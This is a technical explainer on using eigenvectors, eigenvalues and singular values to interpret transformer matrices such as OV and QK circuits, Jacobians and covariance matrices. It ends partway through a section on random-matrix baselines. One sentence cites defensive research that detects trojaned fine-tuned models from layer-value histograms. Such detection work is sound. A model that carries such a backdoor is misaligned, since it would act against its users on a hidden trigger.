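# Eigenvectors, eigenvalues and singular values as tools for understanding neural networks

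## Eigenvectors, singular vectors and the matrices in a neural network

Spectral analysis uses linear algebra to break a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, into directions and a number for each direction. For a square matrix, the directions are its eigenvectors and the numbers are its eigenvalues. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a similar breakdown for a matrix of any shape. Researchers apply these methods to neural networks because most of what a network learns is stored in matrices, some with many millions of entries, and a direction is sometimes meaningful even though a single entry rarely is.

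Some of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used eigenvalues to look for parts of a language model that copy words from earlier in a text. Other researchers study training itself, including how sharply the error surface curves and how many dimensions a layer uses. Both kinds of work need the same small amount of linear algebra, but a mistake in it, such as taking a singular value for an eigenvalue, leads directly to a false claim about the network.

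### Linear maps and eigenvectors

A linear map turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. Scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. Every such map can be written as multiplication by a matrix. An $m \times n$ matrix $A$ takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers to a vector $Ax$ of $m$ numbers. In a network, $x$ usually holds activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input, and $A$ holds weights, the numbers training adjusts.

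Most vectors change direction when a square matrix acts on them. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector $v$ that keeps to its own line:

$$Av = \lambda v.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If it is 2, the matrix doubles $v$; if it is 0, the matrix sends $v$ to zero; if it is negative, the matrix reverses the direction of $v$. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, so people scale them to length one, which still leaves a choice between $v$ and $-v$.

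Goel (2025), in *Eigendecomposition and PCA*, uses a matrix small enough to work by hand:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The definition is equivalent to $(A - \lambda I)v = 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. So $A - \lambda I$ must send some non-zero vector to zero, which happens exactly when its determinant is zero. The determinant of a 2 by 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, so $(2-\lambda)^2 - 1 = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 3$ or $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 3$, the two entries of $v$ must be equal, so $v$ lies along $(1,1)$, and when $\lambda = 1$, they must be negatives of each other, so $v$ lies along $(1,-1)$.

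The eigenvectors make it easy to work out what $A$ does to any other vector. The vector $(1,0)$ is half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$. The matrix triples the first piece and leaves the second unchanged, giving $(1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, -0.5) = (2, 1)$, the same result as ordinary multiplication. Applying $A$ ten times multiplies the first piece by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ and still leaves the second unchanged, so almost any starting vector ends up pointing nearly along $(1,1)$. $A$ also turns a circle into an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, with its long axis along $(1,1)$.

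The two eigenvectors meet at a right angle because $A$ is symmetric: the entry in row $i$, column $j$ equals the entry in row $j$, column $i$. The general result is the spectral theorem. Every symmetric $n \times n$ matrix of real numbers has $n$ real eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and $n$ eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length one, all at right angles to each other, and

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top .$$

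For two eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix $A$, $\lambda_1 (v_1 \cdot v_2) = (Av_1) \cdot v_2 = v_1 \cdot (Av_2) = \lambda_2 (v_1 \cdot v_2)$, where the middle step uses symmetry. If the eigenvalues differ, the dot product must be zero, so the eigenvectors are at right angles. If the eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is an eigenvector, and the choice of a perpendicular pair is arbitrary. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the individual eigenvectors a lot, while the plane they span hardly moves.

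A symmetric matrix $A$ also defines a quadratic form, $x^\top A x$, which takes a vector $x$ and returns one number. By the theorem, $x^\top A x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$. When $x$ has length one, this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so its maximum is the largest eigenvalue, which occurs when $x$ points along the matching eigenvector. Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Linear Algebra Background*, derives the remaining eigenvalues in the same way, by maximising over the directions perpendicular to those already found.

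The trace and determinant of a matrix summarize its eigenvalues, and both can be computed without finding any eigenvectors. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, and the determinant equals their product. For $A$, the trace is $2 + 2 = 3 + 1$ and the determinant is $4 - 1 = 3 \times 1$. Both identities hold for every square matrix if we count repeated and complex eigenvalues. But the trace does not determine the individual eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues, Eigenvectors and Spectral Theorem* (Oveis Gharan and Mukherjee, 2016) works through the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s off it, whose eigenvectors are again $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ but whose eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$. The matrix reverses vectors along $(1,-1)$, which cannot be inferred from its trace of 2.

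### The singular value decomposition

Many weight matrices are not square, and those that are square are seldom symmetric, in which case the eigenvectors need not be at right angles and the eigenvalues need not be real. The SVD has no such restrictions. Any $m \times n$ matrix $M$ is a sum

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Mx = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i \cdot x)\, u_i .$$

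Each term in the second form takes the component of $x$ along an input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a gain $\sigma_i$, and gives the result along an output direction $u_i$. The input directions (right singular vectors) have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions (left singular vectors). The gains are the singular values, which are never negative and are listed by convention with the largest first.

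Finding them is an eigenvector problem in disguise. The matrix $M^\top M$ is always symmetric; its eigenvectors are the input directions and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M^\top M$ are 45 and 5, so the singular values of $M$ are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The input directions are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each divided by $\sqrt 2$. Multiplying them by $M$ gives the output directions, along $(1,3)$ and $(3,-1)$. Written out in full,

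$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 3 and 5, and neither is a singular value. The singular values of a symmetric matrix, however, are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with eigenvalues 3 and $-1$ has singular values 3 and 1. The second term of its singular value decomposition has input direction $(1,-1)$ and output direction $(-1,1)$, so the minus sign is in the singular vectors, and the singular values alone don't show whether the matrix preserves or reverses a direction.

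The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. Often a few singular values are large and the rest are small, so the matrix can be approximated by keeping the first $k$ terms and dropping the others. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $M$ than this approximation. *Low Rank Approximation* (Oveis Gharan, 2025) proves this for two measures of closeness. Under the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, the error is $\sigma_{k+1}$, the first singular value left out. Under the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the squared error is the sum of the squares of all the singular values left out.

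In the spectral norm, no rank-$k$ approximation of $M$ can have an error below $\sigma_{k+1}$. A rank-$k$ matrix sends an $(n-k)$-dimensional space of inputs to zero. The first $k+1$ input directions of $M$ span a $(k+1)$-dimensional space. These dimensions add up to more than $n$, so the two spaces share a nonzero vector. The approximation sends that vector to zero, while $M$ multiplies its length by at least $\sigma_{k+1}$.

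In the example, the first term accounts for 45 of the 50 units of squared Frobenius norm, or 90%. But the full matrix maps the input $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, while the truncated one maps it to $(0,0)$. The theorem weights all input directions equally, whereas a network's activations are not spread evenly over directions, so a term's share of the squared norm does not measure its share of the matrix's effect inside the network.

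### A transformer in outline

Most current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes three main parts: an input encoding, a stack of about 12 to 96 or more blocks, and a final step that produces the prediction. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model on which many interpretability methods were first tested, is a convenient reference for size. According to *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), it has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP. Its vectors have 768 entries.

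The embedding matrix $W_E$ assigns each token a vector, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later component computes an output from the current stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the starting value plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that components interact with the stream linearly. Each component uses one matrix to take its input from the stream and another to add its output, which researchers call reading and writing. They also point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special meaning, which is a major reason to study directions instead.

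Attention heads move information between positions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head at the word "it" may draw on "chicken" and "road". For a destination vector $x_i$ and a source vector $x_j$ at the same position or an earlier one, the head computes a score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the head's internal width. A function called softmax turns the scores for all the sources into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at the destination. Four weight matrices go into this, but they only ever act in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, a bilinear form that scores how strongly one token attends to another. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, a linear map from what the head reads at the source to what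 it writes at the destination. A researcher can study each separately, since one settles where information comes from and the other what arrives.

In GPT-2 Small, both products are 768 by 768 matrices with 589,824 entries each. But the head's internal width is 64, so neither product can have rank above 64, and at least 704 of each product's 768 singular values are exactly zero. An SVD of an OV circuit therefore gives at most 64 directions that the head can read, each paired with the direction it writes in response.

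The order of the factors often causes errors. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the OV circuit is $W_O W_V$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as rows, so the same map is $W_V W_O$. Switching conventions transposes the matrix and swaps its left and right singular vectors. Anyone who applies a formula from one convention to weights stored in the other will mistake the head's inputs for its outputs.

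The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer) comes after the attention heads and works on each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, it computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$, where $g$ is a non-linear function applied to each number separately. Each neuron reads along one direction, passes the result through $g$, and writes along another direction. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares this with the terms of an SVD. The two are similar, but they differ in two ways. First, no single matrix can replace the layer, because $g$ is non-linear. Second, there are more neurons than dimensions in the stream (2,048 to 512 in the original transformer), so the neurons' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, as the singular vectors on each side of an SVD are. The same is true of feature directions in superposition, where a network stores more features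 than it has dimensions.

Before each attention layer and each MLP, the model normalises the input vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Ferrando and colleagues note that if we treat the standard deviation as fixed, the rest of the step is linear apart from the added constant, and we can fold the linear part into the next weight matrix. This is worth doing before decomposing the matrix, because without the learned factors it is not quite the map that the network applies, and its singular vectors will differ from that map's.

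The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last vector in the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If we ignore the final normalisation, the logits are a sum of separate contributions, because the stream is a sum. A head's contribution runs through the product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which maps tokens to tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, that product has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but its rank is at most the head's width. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) starts its spectral analysis from these token-to-token matrices, for both the OV and the QK circuit.

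### The matrices that researchers decompose

Weights are only one of the things in a network that form a matrix. Five kinds come up again and again:

- A weight matrix, or a product of several such as an OV circuit: which directions does this component read, which does it write, and with what gain?
- The covariance matrix of a layer's activations, $C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (x_k - \mu)(x_k - \mu)^\top$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the $N$ activation vectors: along which directions do the activations vary across a dataset, and by how much?
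- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the error that training tries to lower) with respect to the weights: how sharply does the loss bend when the weights move in a given direction?
- The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input: which small changes to this particular input grow on the way through, and which shrink?
- The difference between the weights of two checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different moments in training: in which directions did training change the map, and how many such directions are there?

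An eigenvalue of 3 means something different for each kind of matrix. Let $A$ be the matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it. If $A$ is a weight matrix, it triples the length of an activation vector along $(1,1)$. If $A$ is the covariance matrix of two neurons' activations, the activations have variance 3 along $(1,1)$ and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$. The total variance is 4, the trace of $A$, and three quarters of it lies along $(1,1)$. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, interprets the covariance spectra of real networks this way. A few dominant eigenvalues indicate that most of the variation lies in a low-dimensional subspace, while a flatter spectrum indicates that it is spread over many directions. If $A$ is the Hessian at a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance $t$ along $(1,1)$ raises the loss by about $3t^2/2$, three times as much as the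 same step along $(1,-1)$.

A large eigenvalue or singular value in one of these matrices does not imply a large one in another. Activations may vary greatly along a direction that the next weight matrix shrinks almost to zero, and a weight matrix may have its highest gain along a direction that is absent from real inputs. Decomposing the weights gives no information about the data, and decomposing the covariance matrix does not show what later layers do with the variation.

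The word "spectral" also has several meanings. Mathematicians call the set of a matrix's eigenvalues its spectrum, and machine learning researchers use the same word for the list of singular values. But "spectral bias" is the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, and the spectrum there is one of frequencies. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) look for hidden malicious behaviour in fine-tuned models by comparing "spectra" from before and after fine-tuning. Each of these spectra is a histogram of the values inside a layer, computed without eigenvectors or singular vectors.

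## Choosing a decomposition that fits the matrix

Software will compute both eigenvalues and singular values for any square matrix, so a researcher who picks the wrong one won't see an error. The right choice usually depends on whether the matrix's input and output lie in the same space and, if they do, whether the aim is to find the directions the matrix preserves or those on which it acts most strongly.

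### Whether input and output share a space

Eigenvectors only make sense if we can compare a matrix's input with its output. The textbook chapter *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* (2013) gives the usual rule of using eigenvalues for a map from a space to itself and singular values for a map from one space to another. The first weight matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 Small is 3,072 by 768, so it has singular values but no eigenvalues.

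Eigenvalues can be misleading when a matrix is square only by coincidence. Stacking the value matrices of the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small gives a 768 by 768 matrix. Its input is a residual stream vector, but its output is 12 separate vectors of 64 numbers, and the sizes match only because 12 times 64 is 768. The order of the heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with all their other weights, doesn't change what the model computes, but it reorders the rows of the stacked matrix and changes its eigenvalues. The 2 by 2 identity matrix is a smaller example. Exchanging its rows changes its eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 1 and $-1$, while its singular values remain 1 and 1.

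Eigenvectors are meaningful for an OV circuit because its input and output are both vectors in the residual stream. The same is true of the Jacobian of a whole layer. The QK circuit is a harder case because it takes two residual stream vectors and returns a number, so there is no output vector to compare with the input.

### What a map preserves and where it acts most strongly

For a symmetric matrix, the eigenvectors are enough to answer both questions, but intuitions formed on symmetric matrices carry over badly to other matrices. In 2022 Millidge and Black, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted evidence that the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices often correspond to recognisable topics. A commenter objected that the singular vectors of a symmetric matrix are its eigenvectors, which the matrix only rescales, so they show where it does nothing interesting. The commenter's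 example was a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second. It sends $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ to the same vector, though neither input is a singular vector. Someone else then described the SVD as a list of what a matrix reads, how much it scales what it reads, and what it writes. The commenter withdrew the objection, saying that intuitions about eigenvectors had been misleading. The SVD does explain the example, because the two inputs differ only in the second coordinate, which the matrix scales by zero.

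Once a matrix is not symmetric, the two answers can be very different. Take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, with eigenvectors along $(3,2)$ and $(1,1)$ respectively. But $B$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(-1,-2)$, which is more than twice as long and points partly backward, and the eigenvalues alone would suggest neither effect. $B^\top B$ has eigenvalues of about 29.87 and 0.13, so the singular values of $B$ are about 5.46 and 0.37. The unit input with the largest gain is $(-0.40, 0.91)$, and its output is 5.46 times $(0.58, 0.82)$, a direction 59 degrees away.

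If the two coordinates stand for tokens and $B$ is an OV circuit that maps tokens to logits, attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit, even though both eigenvalues are positive. Elhage and colleagues warn that such matrices exist, which limits what can be concluded from their eigenvalue-based copying statistic.

The eigenvalues can also miss the action altogether:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

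Both eigenvalues of $N$ are zero, but $N$ sends $(0,1)$ to $(10,0)$, a gain of 10, which is its only non-zero singular value. An ordinary attention head could have the same form, for example one that reads the name of a country and writes the name of its capital in an unrelated direction.

Attention patterns provide a real example. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ of one head on one text form a matrix with a row for each destination token. A language model cannot attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are the weights each token puts on itself. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) examines head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small, which attends almost entirely to the previous token. One eigenvalue is 1, because the first token can attend only to itself.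 The rest are near zero, even though the head moves information from nearly every token to the next.

Singular values alone do not show what a map preserves. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, tested this on the OV circuits of 7,304 heads from nine models. They scored each circuit $T$ from 0 to 1 on how close $T^2$ is to a multiple of $T$; a score of 1 means that all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Then they scrambled the connections between what each head reads and what it writes, while keeping every singular value and the subspaces the head reads from and writes to. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001, and the trained circuit scored higher than the scrambled one in 98.6% of heads. The study measured weights, not the text the models produce, but it is enough to show that preservation cannot be read off a plot of singular values.

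### Non-orthogonal, missing and complex eigenvectors

$B$ and $N$ are both non-normal, meaning that they lack a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of $B$ are only 11 degrees apart. To build $(1,0)$ from them we need

$$(1,0) = (3,2) - 2\,(1,1).$$

The two pieces have lengths 3.6 and 2.8, but they mostly cancel, so their sum has length 1. $B$ leaves the first piece unchanged and doubles the second, which gives $(3,2) - (4,4) = (-1,-2)$. Doubling only one piece changes how they cancel, so a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 can reverse the sign of a coordinate.

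A common mistake is to find the size of each piece by taking the dot product of the input with each unit eigenvector, as one would for a symmetric matrix. Here that predicts an output of $(1.69, 1.46)$, with both signs wrong. The correct coefficients come from the left eigenvectors, which are row vectors $\ell$ with $\ell B = \lambda \ell$. The ordinary ones are then called right eigenvectors. If $X$ has the right eigenvectors as its columns, the left eigenvectors are the rows of $X^{-1}$. For $B$ they are $(1,-1)$ and $(-2,3)$, and their dot products with $(1,0)$ are 1 and $-2$, as required. In general, when a matrix has enough eigenvectors,

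$$B = \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\, \ell_i .$$

This has the same read-and-write form as the SVD. The map reads along the left eigenvector $\ell_i$ and writes along the right eigenvector $r_i$. These directions coincide for a symmetric matrix, but for the eigenvalue 1 of $B$ they are 79 degrees apart. Anyone who interprets an eigenvalue of an OV circuit from the right eigenvector alone will learn what the circuit writes but may be quite wrong about what triggers it.

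It is worth checking how non-normal a matrix is before interpreting its eigenvectors. One measure is the Henrici departure,

$$\delta(J) = \frac{\sqrt{\|J\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|J\|_F},$$

which is 0 for a normal matrix and 1 for a matrix like $N$, whose eigenvalues are all zero. For $B$ it is $\sqrt{30-5}/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.91$. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed it for the layer Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and found that it falls from 0.91 in an early layer to 0.47 in a late one. By this measure the early layers are about as far from normal as $B$, and the late ones are still too far for anyone to treat their eigenvectors as orthogonal.

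The missing 25 units of squared norm in $B$ have a simple location. Use perpendicular axes along $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and $B$ becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a Schur form, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. The 5 maps input along $(-1,1)$ to the direction $(1,1)$, and it accounts for most of the largest singular value.

Non-normal matrices also have eigenvalues that are sensitive to small errors in the matrix. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* gives the example of a 3 by 3 matrix with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 whose largest singular value is about 818. A small error in its entries can shift an eigenvalue by up to 604 times the size of the error. For a symmetric matrix, this factor is 1. The singular values of any matrix shift by at most the spectral norm of the error.

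The worst case is a defective matrix, which has too few eigenvectors to span the space. $N$ is defective because its eigenvectors all lie along $(1,0)$. Changing its bottom left entry from 0 to 0.001 moves its eigenvalues from 0 to $\pm 0.1$, and changing it to $-0.001$ moves them to $\pm 0.1i$. In both cases, the singular values only change from 10 and 0 to 10 and 0.001. Trained weights are almost never exactly defective, but the eigenvalues of a nearly defective matrix are almost as sensitive to small changes.

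Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs $a \pm bi$, and each pair describes a rotation. In suitable coordinates, the matrix rotates a plane by the angle whose cosine is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and scales it by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. A quarter turn, for example, has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$ and moves every real direction off its own line. Fernando and Guitchounts report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of their averaged Jacobians, across three models, belong to such pairs. The singular values don't show this rotation, since they are 1 and 1 for both the quarter turn and the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the SVD cannot show it either, but the angle between each input direction and its output direction does. The 98% figure is also weak evidence about the effects of training, because a random matrix has a similar share of complex eigenvalues. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which matches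 the width of Llama's residual stream, has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average if its entries are independent Gaussian numbers, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

### What survives a change of basis

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a claim about the stream should not depend on them. If we replace every vector $x$ with $Rx$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix, the model's matrices must also change for the model to compute the same thing. The matrices for OV and QK circuits change in different ways.

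Suppose we change the basis of the residual stream with an invertible matrix $R$, so that each vector $x$ becomes $Rx$. An OV map $W$ then becomes $RWR^{-1}$, which undoes the change, applies $W$, and redoes the change. If $Wv = \lambda v$, then $Rv$ is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. A QK form $W$ must give the same score $x^\top W y$ when applied to the transformed vectors, so it becomes $R^{-\top} W R^{-1}$, where $R^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. This generally changes the eigenvalues.

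Let $R$ divide the first coordinate by 4, and use $B$ in both roles:

$$RBR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ -8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-\top}BR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -16 & 12 \\ -8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The OV version still has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its largest singular value has risen from 5.46 to 9.03. The QK version's eigenvalues were both positive and are now $-4$ and $-8$, yet every attention score is unchanged. Every $R$ preserves a QK form's rank and whether it is symmetric.

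If $R$ is a rotation, $R^{-\top}$ equals $R$, so the two rules agree and both the eigenvalues and the singular values stay the same. How much the example matters therefore depends on which changes of basis a real transformer allows. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language models to compress them, relies on a theorem that any orthogonal change of basis leaves a transformer's output unchanged, once the learned scales of the normalisation steps have been moved into neighbouring matrices. This fails for other changes of basis, because RMSNorm divides each vector by a multiple of its length and only orthogonal maps preserve length. Normalisation thus fixes one notion of length, and relative to it the eigenvalues of a QK circuit are well defined. They are no longer well defined if a researcher rescales the activations, for instance to give every direction the same variance. Hessians transform in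 the same way as QK forms, which is why sharpness depends on how one parametrises the weights.

QK eigenvalues are easy to over-interpret even when they are well defined. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* finds a real eigenvalue of about $-5.2$ in one head's QK matrix and interprets it as a mechanism that forbids attention to some tokens. The objection above does not apply here, because the axes of the paper's token-to-token matrices are the tokens themselves, so a change of basis in the residual stream cancels out. But for a unit eigenvector $v$, an eigenvalue of $-5.2$ means that a query along $v$ scores $-5.2$ with a key along $v$ and $+5.2$ with a key along $-v$, so the head steers attention from one group of tokens towards an opposing group. Softmax also depends only on differences between scores, so a source with a score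 of $-5$ gets most of the attention if all the others score $-10$. The SVD suits the QK circuit better, because its left singular vectors are query directions, its right singular vectors are key directions, and the two need not match.

The basis inside each head is also arbitrary. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every score the same but doubles the singular values of $W_Q$. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, a companion to the paper on attention patterns, Li (2026) confirmed numerically that random invertible changes of a head's internal basis alter the separate query and key matrices but leave the eigenvalues of their product unchanged to about 14 decimal places. The product is therefore the matrix to decompose, and the same is true for $W_O$ and $W_V$.

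The eigenvalues of a product can be found without forming the large matrix. The matrices $PQ$ and $QP$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a 768 by 768 OV circuit $W_O W_V$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_O$. Swapping the order can change the singular values, however. For example, $N$ is the column $(10,0)$ times the row $(0,1)$. Multiplying them in the other order gives the single number 0, which matches the eigenvalue of $N$ but not its gain of 10. Elhage and colleagues later found that their own software library had made this mistake when computing a Frobenius norm, which depends only on the singular values. As a result, their diagram of how strongly the heads in a two-layer model read each other's output was wrong. The corrected diagram had more connections, and it showed that two of the induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token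 and repeat what followed it, read from an additional head.

### Normalisation and rotary positions

A normalisation step can be folded into a circuit's weight matrix $W$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of learned scales and let $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Apart from the division by the standard deviation and the learned constants, an OV circuit in a LayerNorm model applies $WDC$. A QK circuit reads through the normalisation on both sides, so it applies $CDWDC$. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so $C$ drops out of both expressions.

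For an OV circuit, folding in $D$ is not a change of basis, since the head reads from the normalised stream but writes to the stream itself. Its eigenvalues therefore change. If the first learned scale in our two-dimensional example is 2 and the second is 1, then

$$BD = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 3 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues go from 1 and 2 to $1 \pm 1.73i$, a rotation by 60 degrees with a gain of 2. Someone who skipped the folding would report two preserved directions in a map that has none.

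Centring removes the all-ones direction from a component's input. In two dimensions this direction is $(1,1)$, the eigenvector of $B$ with the larger eigenvalue, 2. The head never receives this direction, so the eigenvalues of $BC$ are 1 and 0. Later components centre their inputs too, so we can also remove the all-ones direction from the head's output. By the swap rule, this doesn't change the eigenvalues, but it can change the singular values, so we should do it before computing an SVD.

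LayerNorm also removes the freedom to rotate. *KroQuant* (2026) applied a random rotation before each of several normalisation steps and undid it afterwards. The result differed from the unrotated output by at most about two millionths for RMSNorm, but by up to 0.92 for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and so treats the all-ones direction differently from every other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) restores the freedom by rewriting LayerNorm as centring, then RMSNorm, then the learned scales and constants, and absorbing the centring and the scales into neighbouring linear layers.

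Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which affect the QK circuit but leave the OV circuit alone. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations at positions $i$ and $j$ combine into a single rotation $P_{j-i}$ that depends only on the distance, and the score (before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) becomes

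$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top P_{j-i} W_K\, x_j .$$

With rotary position embeddings, a head has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, and $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the matrix for a token attending to itself. In a head with one pair of coordinates, $W_Q = W_K = I$, and a rotation of one radian per token (the fastest frequency in the standard scheme), both eigenvalues are 1 at distance zero. At a distance of three tokens they are about $-0.99 \pm 0.14i$, so the head gives higher scores to keys that point away from the query.

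Li's experiments show that this matters in practice. In small two-layer models with RoPE, Li added a training penalty that made $W_Q^\top W_K$ almost perfectly symmetric. A head would be expected to treat forwards and backwards alike if that matrix alone determined its scores. The models still formed heads that attend to the previous token, with the same pattern of scores over distance as in unconstrained models. Li also took one previous-token head in Pythia-410m, an open research model, and removed the part of its score that differs between equal distances forwards and backwards. The model's loss on repeated random sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24.

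The table assumes that the researcher has already folded in the normalisation.

| Matrix | Valid decomposition | Invalid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix or Hessian | Eigenvectors; the SVD gives the same directions | Treating the eigenvalues as independent of the units of each coordinate |
| MLP weight matrix, or the stacked value matrices of a layer | SVD | Any use of eigenvalues, even if the matrix is square |
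| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ or $W_O$ of a single head | SVD of the product it belongs to | Taking the singular values of one factor as the head's gains |
| OV circuit | Left and right eigenvectors for what it preserves; SVD for what it reads and writes most strongly | Taking the largest eigenvalue as the largest gain, or zero eigenvalues as inactivity |
| QK circuit | SVD, with query directions on the left and key directions on the right | Taking a negative eigenvalue as suppressed attention |
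| QK circuit with RoPE | SVD at a stated distance | Applying the spectrum of $W_Q^\top W_K$ to all distances |
| Attention pattern | SVD | Taking eigenvalues near zero to mean that the head moves nothing |
| Layer Jacobian | Eigenvalues with a Schur form; SVD for gains | Treating the eigenvectors as orthogonal, or complex pairs as a sign of learning |

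## Testing a spectrum against chance

To interpret the spectrum of a trained weight matrix, we need to compare it with the spectrum of an untrained matrix of the same shape, because the singular values of a random matrix are also far from equal. In a large square matrix with independent random entries, the larger half of the singular values accounts for about 89% of the squared Frobenius norm. Someone who found that figure in a trained network could easily mistake it for evidence of low-rank structure.

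### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Random matrix theory gives the answer for large matrices. Suppose an $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, almost all of its singular values lie between

$$s_- = \sigma(\sqrt n - \sqrt m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_+ = \sigma(\sqrt n + \sqrt m),$$

and their density in that range, which people call the bulk, is

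$$p(s) = \frac{\sqrt{(s_+^2 - s^2)(s^2 - s_-^2)}}{\pi \sigma^2 m\, s}.$$

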